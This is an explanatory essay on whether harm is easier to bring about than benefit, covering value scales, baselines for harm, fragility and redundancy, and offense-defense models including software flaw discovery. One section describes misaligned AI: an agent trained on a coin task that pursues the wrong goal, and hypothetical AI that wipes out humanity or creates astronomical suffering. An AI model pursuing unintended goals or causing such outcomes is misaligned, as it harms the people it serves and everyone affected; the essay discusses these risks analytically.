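# Is harm easier to engineer than benefit?

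## What the claim says and how ease is measured

A building takes months or years to put up and can burn down in minutes. Many people conclude from cases like this that destroying is easier than creating, and some make the broader claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu defend a version of the broader claim in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, where they write that causing great harm is "much easier than to benefit to the same extent". Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future infer from the same idea that a terrible future would be easier to bring about than a wonderful one.

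The claim has critics even in its modest form. The bioethicist John Harris thinks it looks true only until someone examines it, and in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) he calls it "totally implausible". Part of the disagreement comes from the claim's ambiguous wording. "Harm" covers both taking a good thing away and producing a bad one. "Easier" may refer to how often a chance comes up, what a person must give up to take it, or something else. Whether an act counts as a harm or a benefit also depends on what one compares it with.

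### A scale with a zero point

Comparing harms with benefits requires a scale with a zero point, an outcome that is neither good nor bad. Value is whatever makes an outcome better than that, and disvalue is whatever makes it worse. For whole worlds, the zero point can be a world with no sentient life, since nobody there enjoys or suffers anything. For a single plot of land, it can be an empty plot.

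A harm can be a loss of value, which is a fall from a good outcome towards the zero point, or active disvalue, which is an outcome below the zero point. Suppose an arsonist burns down a hospital worth +100 while nobody is inside. The value of the site falls from +100 to 0, a harm of 100. Now suppose somebody sets up a prison for torture, worth −100, on an empty plot. The value of that plot falls from 0 to −100, which is also a harm of 100. The arsonist needs only a can of petrol, but the torturer needs builders, guards, food and probably a doctor, since prisoners have to be kept alive to go on suffering.

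| What somebody does | Change in value | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and runs the hospital | 0 to +100 | Construction, staff, supplies |
| Burns the hospital down | +100 to 0 | A can of petrol |
| Builds and runs the torture prison | 0 to −100 | Construction, staff, supplies |
| Frees the prisoners and burns the prison down | −100 to 0 | A set of keys and a can of petrol |

Destroying is easier than creating in both halves of the table, which makes harm easy above zero but benefit easy below it. The everyday observation about buildings therefore supports the claim about harm only when the harm is a loss of value. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that when a life is worse than non-existence, killing benefits a person more than saving would. They set such cases aside on the assumption that life is normally worth living. Their gravest example, a nuclear war that exterminates all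 sentient life on Earth, would reduce value enormously, but only to zero.

*No Easy Eutopia*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses gambles to define what numbers such as +100 mean when they measure the value of a whole future. A "eutopia", or near-best future, is one that achieves at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if an even gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than the certainty of that other future. If extinction is worth 0 and eutopia is worth 100, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the other future must be worth less than 50. The same method works for negative values. A future is worth −100 if an even gamble between it and the +100 future is exactly as good as a lifeless world, since 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. People will disagree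 about which bad future fits that description, but they will mean the same thing by −100.

Human extinction is at the zero point only if nothing sentient remains or comes afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale, points out in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that futures without humans could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

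A few philosophers doubt that positive value exists, including Knutsson (2025) in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. If they are right, the hospital is good only because it removes pain, nothing could be better than a lifeless world, and it makes no sense to ask whether utopia is harder to reach than its opposite. The claim that harm is easier than benefit depends on both positive and negative value existing, and most people who argue over the claim assume that they do.

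### Four measures of ease

**Opportunity** is how often someone is in a position to cause the harm or benefit. Persson and Savulescu give the example of a driver in a densely populated area, who could plough into a crowd on any ordinary day. Most drivers never get the chance to save as many people. Harris answers with cases of quick rescue, such as someone raising the alarm in a burning school, or the passenger Jasper Schuringa jumping on a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu accept that such rescues happen but deny that they happen often. In these examples, harm is easier in the sense that opportunities for it are more common. Once an opportunity arises, harm is not clearly easier, since Schuringa's rescue took courage and a few seconds.

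**Cost** is the money, labour, time and energy that the act uses up, given the opportunity. By this measure, benefit can be surprisingly easy. Persson and Savulescu cite an estimate that most people in affluent countries could save about 1,350 lives each over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies. They reply that this depends on special circumstances, namely vast global inequality and agencies that other people have already worked to create. Social arrangements also affect the cost of harm, since law and security measures make murder more costly and there are no comparable agencies to make it easier. They think a fair comparison would imagine those deterrents gone and efficient "harm agencies" in their place. That is reasonable for comparing harm and benefit in the abstract, but it is a poor guide to what people can do at low cost in the world as it is.

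**Design** is how precisely someone must specify an outcome to bring it about. We can picture it as the share of possible arrangements that would produce the outcome. If ten yes-or-no choices must all be right, one arrangement in 1,024 works; if only one of the ten matters, half of them do. Persson and Savulescu give the example of smallpox. They write that colonial settlers spread it by handing out infected blankets, which took almost no medical knowledge, while protection required the development of a vaccine. But a design has to be found only once. A nurse with a ready-made vaccine may need hardly more effort per person than a settler with a blanket, so harm can have a large advantage in design but only a small one in effort.

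**Unaimed likelihood** is the chance that an outcome arises when nobody is trying to bring it about. Earthquakes can flatten hospitals but don't build torture prisons, which suggests that accidents tend to destroy value and seldom produce active disvalue. Natural selection is a serious counterexample, because it has no aims and, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, has produced vast amounts of misery among wild animals. The Center also suggests that fewer arrangements of matter would amount to something people value highly than would amount to strong suffering, so accidents should produce suffering more often, though it concedes that blind processes could produce unintended pleasure. Nobody has counted the arrangements, and a count would settle the matter only if blind processes were equally likely to produce each one, which is not true of natural selection.

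An outcome that is likely when nobody aims for it may still be uncommon once people are trying for something else. A ploughed field left alone fills with weeds and almost never with wheat, but the world has a great deal of wheat because farmers sow it.

### Harm compared with what?

If a driver who gets home without hitting anyone has benefited each pedestrian along the way, then almost nothing is easier than benefiting people, and the claim that harm is easier is false. Persson and Savulescu accept that this would follow, but they define benefiting people as acting so that those people become better off than they would have been without the action. Under this definition, refraining from harm does not count as a benefit.

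The opposite choice of baseline, the situation against which one measures a change, has an equally drastic effect. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent done something else. Keeping one's money then harms everyone it would otherwise have helped, so harm takes no effort. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether harm or benefit counts as easier before anyone examines the evidence.

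Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to make the choice explicit. Their definition gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and adds a default utility for what the person could reasonably expect. An event harms the person if it causes an outcome that is worse than an alternative and has a utility below the default. They apply this to a customer who considers tipping a waiter and decides against it. In the United States, where the waiter's income depends on tips, the default includes the tip, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same act with the same consequences does not harm the waiter. Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule for setting the default, and they regard the room this leaves for disagreement as a merit of their account.

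*Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) objects that this default varies from case to case, and that a truly comparative definition needs only the difference between what happened and what would have happened. Beckers and colleagues point out that the paper's own account also uses a default, in the form of a default action, so it still requires a choice of baseline, but in a different part of the theory.

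The same event can count as a harm or a benefit depending on what it is compared with. In an example that Beckers and colleagues analyze, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. They assign a utility of 0 to the collision the car avoided, 0.5 to the injury, and 1 to escaping unhurt. The swerve is therefore a benefit of 0.5 compared with the collision, but a harm of 0.5 compared with escaping unhurt. The manufacturer prefers the first comparison, while Bob, who believes he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him, prefers the second.

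For questions about ease, the most useful baseline is what would have happened if the actor had done nothing, because it leaves open whether harm is easier than benefit. By this baseline, arson is a harm, putting out a fire is a benefit, and walking past the hospital is neither. The baseline implies no moral judgment about omissions, which Persson and Savulescu allow may be morally equivalent to actions. It also differs from the zero point, so a fire that takes the hospital from +100 to +40 is a harm even though the outcome is still well above zero.

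### AI objectives, misaligned AI and s-risks

The claim matters for AI because an AI system may pursue a goal that nobody quite chose. A system's objective is the quantity that its developers train or build it to increase. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its score on that objective. The score often captures only part of what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that learns to predict the next word in a text, when its developers want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information.

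A misaligned AI pursues something other than what its makers intended. This can happen because the objective captured their intention poorly, or because the system learned the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

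*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions of misalignment, some about a system's goals and others about its behaviour, and finds that they share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. It notes that a system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. The term therefore doesn't specify how good or bad a system's effects are. A misaligned AI might be a nuisance or might kill everyone, and an AI that faithfully carries out a torturer's wishes is aligned with its user but produces active disvalue.

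*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a range of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI. The AI might wipe out humanity and do nothing else of note, or keep humans as pets, limiting what they could become but not causing immense suffering. Both outcomes are losses of value. It might instead wipe out humanity and then simulate many suffering alien civilisations, or fill the universe with experiences of severe suffering. These outcomes create disvalue on an enormous scale.

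People who study s-risks, short for suffering risks, are concerned with outcomes of that last sort. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and argues for distinguishing them from extinction, which the older term "existential risk" grouped with them. A future can contain an s-risk and still be good overall. The Center gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Such a future would still be very good according to many moral views.

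DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of large projects with other goals, agential ones come from beings who intend harm, and natural ones arise without anyone's intervention. For incidental and natural s-risks, the relevant measure of ease is how likely they are to happen without anyone aiming for them. For agential ones, a malicious actor's opportunities and the resources needed to produce the suffering matter more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, so people can be concerned about them without thinking they are the easiest catastrophe to cause.

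By which measures is harm easier to engineer than benefit? Does the answer hold for active disvalue as well as for loss of value? Which AI outcomes does the answer give people most reason to work on preventing?

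## Why working systems are easier to break than to build

A common explanation for why harm is easy is that a working system needs many things to go right at once and can fail when one of them goes wrong. Persson and Savulescu used this idea in a 2008 paper as the first step in an argument for improving people's moral character by biological means, and defended it in their 2011 reply to Harris. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, attack other parts of the argument but count this premise among its "relatively uncontroversial" starting points, while noting that Harris disputes it.

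### The argument from necessary conditions

Persson and Savulescu point out that a driver could plough into a crowd any day but seldom gets the chance to save as many people. They think this difference in opportunity explains why every society's moral code strongly forbids killing members of the group but makes fewer and weaker demands to help them.

Persson and Savulescu suppose, for the sake of argument, that chances to save were as common as chances to kill. A person stays alive only while a very large number of conditions hold, such as a beating heart, air to breathe and intact arteries. Removing any one of them can end the life, so preserving it means keeping them all in place. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls when someone pulls out a single card. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they extend the point to ecosystems, where damage to one part may bring down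 the whole.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about time in *The Great Asymmetry*. When the French revolutionaries guillotined the chemist Lavoisier, his friend Lagrange remarked that cutting off the head had taken an instant and that France might not produce another like it in a century. Gould argued that complex systems can only be built in sequence, with each step depending on earlier ones, but can be destroyed without retracing those steps. The moa, a giant bird of New Zealand, evolved over millions of years, and the last one died in a moment. Yet Gould also thought that people perform some 10,000 small kindnesses for every act of great cruelty. Cities and species exist because slow building has gone on in far more places, and for far longer, than quick destruction.

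Persson and Savulescu also argue that harms can be larger than benefits. In their view, a killer causes the whole loss of the victim's future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many conditions for that future and so can't take full credit for it. They also describe "Ultimate Harm", which is making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A nuclear superpower might be able to cause it, but nobody could provide the equivalent benefit of guaranteeing that worthwhile life will continue forever.

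### Harris's objections

Rescues like Schuringa's on the airliner are rare, as Persson and Savulescu reply, so his case does little to weaken the claim about opportunity. But it also shows that the necessary-conditions argument can favor the rescuer. A bomb plot succeeds only if the bomber gets the explosive on board, it goes off, and nobody interferes, so Schuringa had to remove only one of these conditions to stop it.

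Harris also argues that a vaccine that ends a disease for good will probably save at least as many lives as the disease had taken. Persson and Savulescu answer that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, while spreading it deliberately would be much quicker. They add that even if protecting people from one disease were as easy as infecting them, a killer could switch to another weapon.

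The point about speed doesn't answer Harris's point about size. Once a disease is gone, people go on escaping it for generations with little further effort, just as a death goes on depriving its victim. The point about other weapons is better, but it proves something narrower than intended. Keeping a particular person alive means blocking every cause of death, while killing that person takes only one. But someone who wants to save *as many people* as a killer could kill doesn't have to block every cause, because they can look for whichever threat is easiest to remove.

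In Harris's third case, a madman is about to set off a doomsday machine, and a bystander kills him, saving the world as quickly as the madman would have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu reply that the madman would have done more harm than the bystander does good, because he would have ended worthwhile life forever, while the bystander leaves it exposed to the next madman or an asteroid. Harris himself writes that there is "no such thing as ensuring safety", and they take this as a concession. Whether it is one depends on how they divide the credit for a rescue.

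### Sharing the credit for a saved life

Suppose Maria is choking in a restaurant and has 40 good years ahead of her if she survives. A waiter clears her airway. At the next table, a poisoner kills a man who also had 40 good years ahead of him. The waiter and the poisoner have each made a difference of 40 years.

Persson and Savulescu would give the waiter less credit, because Maria will also need farmers, doctors and a good deal of luck to enjoy those years. But the poisoner's victim would have needed them too. If his heart had been about to fail a week later, the poison would have deprived him of only a week. Poison is enough to end a life, but the size of the loss depends on all the other conditions that would have kept the victim alive and well. They reduce the benefit of the rescue because it depends on these conditions, but don't reduce the harm of the killing for the same reason.

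Their own definition of benefiting supports the same conclusion. It compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the action, and without the waiter Maria would have died that evening. The definition doesn't require dividing her 40 years among everyone who helps her live them.

The same problem affects their claim that donors to aid agencies cannot take full credit for the lives they save. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same effect, in the sense that it would not have happened without any one of them. If a debater wins by two judges' votes to one, the debater would have lost if either of those two judges had voted the other way.

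The post uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how dividing credit can mislead people. Four rescuers can save 100 people, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save 50 people alone. An equal division credits each rescuer with 25 of the 100 lives, so going elsewhere looks twice as good, even though 50 people would then live instead of 100.

The same reasoning applies to the doomsday machine. Suppose a long future for life on Earth is worth 100, but even if the madman fails, there is only an even chance of reaching it because a later disaster may end everything first. If we treat whatever comes before such a disaster as worth nothing, for simplicity, the prospect of that future is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The madman destroys that much if he succeeds, and the bystander preserves the same amount by stopping him, so later dangers reduce the harm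 and the benefit equally.

The idea of Ultimate Harm still has some merit when applied to repeated attempts. Suppose one would-be destroyer appears each year, and defenders stop each one with probability 0.99. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, because the defenders have to succeed every time. Each rescue is a benefit no smaller than the harm it prevents, but it doesn't remove the need for the next rescue.

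Lasting protection therefore has to come from lowering the yearly risk, which returns to Harris's point about permanent prevention. Persson and Savulescu worry that faster scientific progress will raise the risk by giving more people the means of destruction. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that the same progress might provide the means of moral improvement they hope for.

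### What backups and repair change

The calculation for the hundred years also applies to a machine with 100 parts. If every part is necessary, and each works with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the machine works about 37% of the time. A machine with ten such parts works about 90% of the time, and one with 1,000 about 0.004% of the time. In general, *n* independent conditions that each hold with probability *p* will all hold with probability *pⁿ*. For 100 parts to work together 99% of the time, each would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

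These numbers make ordinary survival hard to explain, even though they seem to support the house of cards comparison. If a life depended on thousands of conditions, each with even a small daily chance of failing, hardly anyone would live through a week. Most people live for decades, so the conditions must be extremely reliable or have substitutes. Air almost never runs out. A person with one failed kidney can live on the other, and someone whose usual shop has closed can buy bread somewhere else.

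If each of the machine's 100 parts has a backup that can do the same job and fails independently, a part and its backup both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance that at least one part in every pair keeps working is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The machine now has twice as many parts but breaks down about 1% of the time instead of 63%. A system's fragility therefore depends heavily on how many of its parts have no substitute, not on complexity alone.

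Redundancy, which means having backup parts, helps more against accidents than against enemies. If the machine has no backups, removing any one part stops it. If every part has a backup, someone removing parts at random would have to take out 17 of the 200 before the machine was more likely than not to have stopped. A saboteur who knows the design needs to remove only two, a part and its backup. The driver and the crowd are closer to the saboteur's case, because a person who means to kill will aim at something the body cannot replace.

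The 99% figure also depends on the backups failing independently. A hospital may have mains power and an emergency generator, but if both run through the same basement, one flood can cut off both. If a tenth of each part's failures come from a shared cause that also disables its backup, each pair fails with a probability of about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001. The machine then works about 90% of the time, which makes breakdowns roughly ten times as common.

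The ease with which one driver can kill ten people is weak evidence about the ease of killing everyone. An individual has one heart, but a society has many farmers and hospitals, and killing any one person will seldom stop it. To destroy a society, an attacker or an accident has to cause correlated failure, disabling the substitutes along with the originals. A nuclear war might do that. Slower processes might too, and Agar observes in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that Persson and Savulescu's own book gives most prominence to climate change as a route to Ultimate Harm.

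When a stoppage is temporary, repair can do as much as redundancy to keep a system running. A part that runs for 99 days between failures and takes one day to mend works 99% of the time, so a machine with 100 such parts and no backups is fully working about 37% of the time. If mending takes a tenth of a day, the figure rises to about 90%. Quick repair also limits the damage from sabotage, since a factory that restarts after two hours loses only two hours' output.

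Neither a dead person nor an extinct species can be brought back. Persson and Savulescu rely heavily on this irreversibility in their 2024 paper. They write that someone who creates a good life must keep acting to sustain it and keep it good, but someone who painlessly ends it need do nothing more for the good to be absent forever. Irreversibility is a sounder basis for the asymmetry than sharing out credit. It explains why the failure of one part can be catastrophic in a body but only a nuisance in a power station, which can be restarted.

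Even where repair is possible, people may not know how to do it. *The Wisdom of Nature*, a paper on human enhancement, cites a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. If the claim is right, doctors spent most of history trying to repair bodies and on balance damaged them. The paper notes that one might expect fixing a broken system to be easier than improving a working one, since it may be possible to find what has broken. But doctors who didn't know how the body works found it hard to help, even when they meant well and the patient was already ill. Throughout those centuries, bodies healed wounds and fought off infections by means that no doctor had designed.

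### Counting the ways to fail

People sometimes trace the ease of destruction to entropy, which in physics measures how many microscopic arrangements could produce a given overall state. *Entropy as Time's Arrow*, a page on the online reference HyperPhysics, illustrates the idea with bricks, which can form a jumbled pile in many more ways than a neat stack. Molecules likewise tend to move from states with few possible arrangements to states with many, simply because there are more ways to be in the latter.

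The argument is that few arrangements of a system's parts work, so a random change to a working system is likely to do damage. Ten different books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is alphabetical. Swapping any two books breaks alphabetical order, and shuffling them will almost never restore it. Similarly, Sterelny explains in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* that an organism's parts fit one another so closely that almost all large random changes are disasters. For example, a horn would harm a horse unless the horse also had a stronger skull and neck to carry it, even though the horn might seem a useful weapon.

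This is a good reason to expect large accidents to damage things that work. It is a much weaker reason to expect destruction to outpace construction over time, because a process that keeps its successes doesn't have to find a working arrangement in one go. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, and someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 tries are enough. Natural selection works more like the clicking lock, because organisms with small useful changes tend to leave more offspring and later changes add to earlier ones. It produced the horse this way, although Sterelny notes that the process is slow, taking tens of thousands of years to make a significant change in large, slowly reproducing organisms.

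Physics also doesn't support the idea that entropy is a force for ruin. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, but that is no reason to expect a sound wall to collapse tomorrow. Molecules are always moving, but bricks stay where they are until something disturbs them. Builders and living bodies can create order in one place while releasing heat that increases entropy elsewhere, so building a house increases total entropy, just as burning one does. Astronomy magazine (2017) points out that if the early universe had had no room for its entropy to grow, nothing would have changed and there would be no galaxies, stars or planets.

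A larger difficulty is that most arrangements that fail to work are not bad in themselves. Nearly every way to rearrange a hospital's bricks, wires and beds produces rubble, which has no value rather than negative value. A working torture chamber is a rare arrangement, just as a working hospital is. Persson and Savulescu argue that if things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, accidents will probably make matters worse. That is right when the starting point is good, because rubble is worse than a working hospital.

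### Breakdown below zero

However, accidents can produce active disvalue when a system breaks down only partly. Persson and Savulescu point out that a good life takes constant effort to find food, shelter and medicine, and that people who do nothing will suffer from thirst, hunger and cold. An injury can likewise leave someone alive and in constant pain. No one has to build anything for this to happen, because the body already exists and enough of it still works for the person to suffer.

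How often breakdown leads to suffering rather than death depends on which conditions fail. Suppose a life depends on 100 conditions, each holding with probability 0.99 and none with a backup. Ninety keep the person alive, and the other ten make the life worth living, so losing any of those ten leaves a life worse than nothing. The person has a good life about 37% of the time, is dead about 60% of the time, and is alive and miserable about 4% of the time. If instead ten conditions keep the person alive and 90 make the life worth living, the chance of a good life is still 37%, but the chance of death falls to about 10% and the chance of misery rises to about 54%. Both lives are equally fragile, but breakdown in the second usually leaves the person with a life worse than nothing instead of killing them.

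Nobody knows which split is closer to the truth for people, and many conditions belong on both lists. A person without water suffers and then dies within days. For the suffering to last, they need enough water to survive, along with everything else that keeps them alive. Long-lasting misery therefore depends on a working system almost as much as happiness does.

Persson and Savulescu concede that killing benefits someone whose life is worse than non-existence, and in their 2024 paper they extend this concession to a whole world. If the world were hellish, painlessly ending all sentient life might do a great deal of good, and that good would last without further effort. They set this case aside because they are asking about the prospects for a future better than non-existence, but it matters a great deal to the general claim that harm is easier to engineer than benefit.

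A torture prison might need 100 things to go right, such as guards turning up, locks holding and food arriving. If each is 99% reliable and has no backup, the prison runs as intended about 37% of the time, the same as a hospital with 100 equally reliable conditions. The prison's owners can add spare locks and extra guards, just as a hospital can add generators.

Persson and Savulescu nevertheless suggest that a good world is probably harder to maintain than one worse than non-existence. One of their reasons is that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest happiness, but this concerns intensity rather than fragility. Their other reason is that destroying something that functions well is easier than keeping it going. This makes a good world harder to maintain than an empty one, but not harder than a hellish one, because its inhabitants also need functioning bodies to keep suffering.

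Some suffering persists without anyone maintaining it. Wild animals starve and die of disease in great numbers, and their populations survive because other animals are born. But reproduction is a kind of repair that keeps a population going whether its members' lives are good or bad. The system's fragility on its own makes it easier for the animals to die out, but it isn't what makes their lives bad.

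## Attack and defence

Unlike accidents, attackers look for gaps in a defence, and defenders can close those gaps once they know about them. Defenders have had the advantage in some periods of military history, although the necessary-conditions argument alone implies that attackers would usually win, because they need to break only one of the things defenders must protect. Castles favoured defenders until cannons could knock down their walls, and machine guns and barbed wire held up attacking armies for much of the First World War.

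Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. They disagree about how to measure it, whether it has changed much over the centuries, and whether an advantage for attackers always makes people worse off.

### A ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the offence-defence balance in two ways in a 1978 article. One is how much a state achieves by spending money on attack compared with spending it on defence, and the other is how much a state gains by striking first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate idea. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) extend this definition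 to other kinds of attack, including attacks on computers.

If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost is 3:1, which favours defence. A ratio of 1:2 favours attack.

The ratio can differ for every pair of opponents and every goal. The Course Correct's *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance* describes a hypothetical country on the plains that faces a ratio of 3:1 if it tries to seize half of its mountainous neighbour. The ratio for seizing all of it might be only 1:1, because the neighbour has too few people to defend the whole territory. If the mountain country invaded the plains instead, the ratio might be 1:6. Multiplying the first and last ratios gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which is below 1, so both countries get more for their money by attacking than by defending. This is true even for the plains country,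 which attacks at 3:1, because defending itself is even more expensive.

Scholars also dispute what the ratio should include. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, note that some writers count only weapons, while others add geography and military doctrine, and that some apply the idea to single campaigns and others to whole wars. Their own definition includes everything that affects an attacker's chance of winning except the amount of arms on each side. Their example is Nazi Germany's decision to group its tanks in independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry. The same tanks would have been less useful for attack if they had moved at walking pace, so a list of weapons is not enough to work out the balance.

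Governments have often misjudged the balance between attack and defence, even when their survival was at stake. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that most analysts before 1914 failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence. Bressler and colleagues list later invasions that the attackers expected to be quick but which turned into years of attrition, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

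### Why more spending helps attackers first

A fixed ratio also assumes that scale doesn't matter. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million of defences, then $6 million should be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption by using a contest success function, a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

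Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is a measure of the attacker's success, such as the number of soldiers who break through. The function can show how S changes when both sides double their investment.

Their model of a ground invasion shows why the answer can change with scale. Suppose a border has ten mountain passes, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the passes. The attacker fills as many passes as it can. Defending soldiers have cover, so each stops two attacking soldiers.

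| Soldiers in each army | Defenders in each pass | Passes attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in size in every row, but the attacker does better as both grow from 1,000 to 2,000 and worse as both grow from 3,000 to 5,000. When the armies are small, the defender holds some passes so thinly that the attacker can overwhelm them. As the armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold every pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

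They see the same process in the Second World War. France fortified only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around the fortifications. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have been able to close the gap. In 1944 the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own in Normandy. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended all the likely sites more easily.

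Defence will win at high levels of investment if defenders can cover every point of attack and hold the points they cover. Missile defences probably can't cover every point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets past them hits the ship. A quarter of the missiles then hit, so 10 missiles cause 2.5 hits on average and 100 missiles cause 25, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. The ship would be safe if it could fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might do better, because they can hover near what they are defending and take on several attackers in turn.

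### A hundred software flaws

Flaws in a computer program are like the mountain passes, in that an intruder can get in through them. A defender who knows about a flaw can issue a patch, which corrects the program. A flaw that an attacker knows about but the defender doesn't is called a zero day.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. The attacker finds 100*q* flaws on average. The defender misses a fraction 1 − *q* of these, so the attacker alone knows

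100 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

flaws. That is 9 flaws when *q* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same numbers when both sides search equally hard. Better search tools therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. The security expert Bruce Schneier expects that defenders will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software, which would leave attackers with none.

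This result depends on defenders patching the flaws they find. If only half of the patches reach the computers that need them before an attack, the attacker can use 100 × *q* × (1 − 0.5*q*) flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if every patch arrives in time | Usable if half the patches do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |

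If no more than half the patches arrive in time, the turning point disappears and every improvement in search tools helps the attacker, up to tools that find every flaw.

The number of flaws also has to be small enough for defenders to find most of them. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the defender will have found only about one of the attacker's 100, leaving the attacker about 99 usable flaws. If both sides find twice as many, the attacker has about 196. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used similar reasoning in 2005 to question whether searching for flaws helps defenders much. Programmers also add flaws as they write new code, so defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

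How much more thoroughly one side searches can matter more than any of this. If the attacker finds 90% of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 10%, the attacker can use 81 that the defender missed. If the percentages are reversed, the attacker can use only one. Developers have a chance to find flaws first because they can search a program before they release it.

Defenders also benefit when both sides use similar tools, because the two sides then tend to find the same flaws. If they find exactly the same ones, the attacker has no unpatched flaws left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might make discoveries overlap more than human searches do, which could offset some of the attacker's early advantage.

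Counting flaws can make defenders look safer than they are, since an intruder may need only one. When each side finds 99% of the 100 flaws, the attacker has only one usable flaw on average, but still has a 63% chance of having at least one.

Defenders can improve their odds by making the attacker get past several barriers, because the attacker then needs several things to go right. Suppose the same 100 flaws are divided equally among five layers of security, and the attacker needs a usable flaw in every layer. The attacker's chance of getting through falls from 63% to about 0.02%. But if each side finds only 90% of the flaws, that chance is about 44% even with five layers, so layers are a poor substitute for finding and fixing flaws.

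### Whether the balance changes

These models imply that new technology could greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that it seldom has. His graph of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013 shows large variation from year to year but almost no long-run trend, even though the period begins with swords and ends with nuclear weapons. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without noticeably changing the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

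Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. Invaders must hold the land they conquer, and hackers must secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier is therefore also a problem for the attackers who use it.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence. The balance concerns a particular pair of opponents, while the death rate depends on how many wars break out and how long they last. An advantage for defenders can discourage wars, but it can also make them longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. A steady death rate could therefore hide large changes in the balance.

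The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, a far larger share than the four most powerful groups could have held 100,000 years ago. This is consistent with a long-run advantage for conquest, but territory isn't a reliable measure either, since countries can also grow by settlement, purchase or voluntary union.

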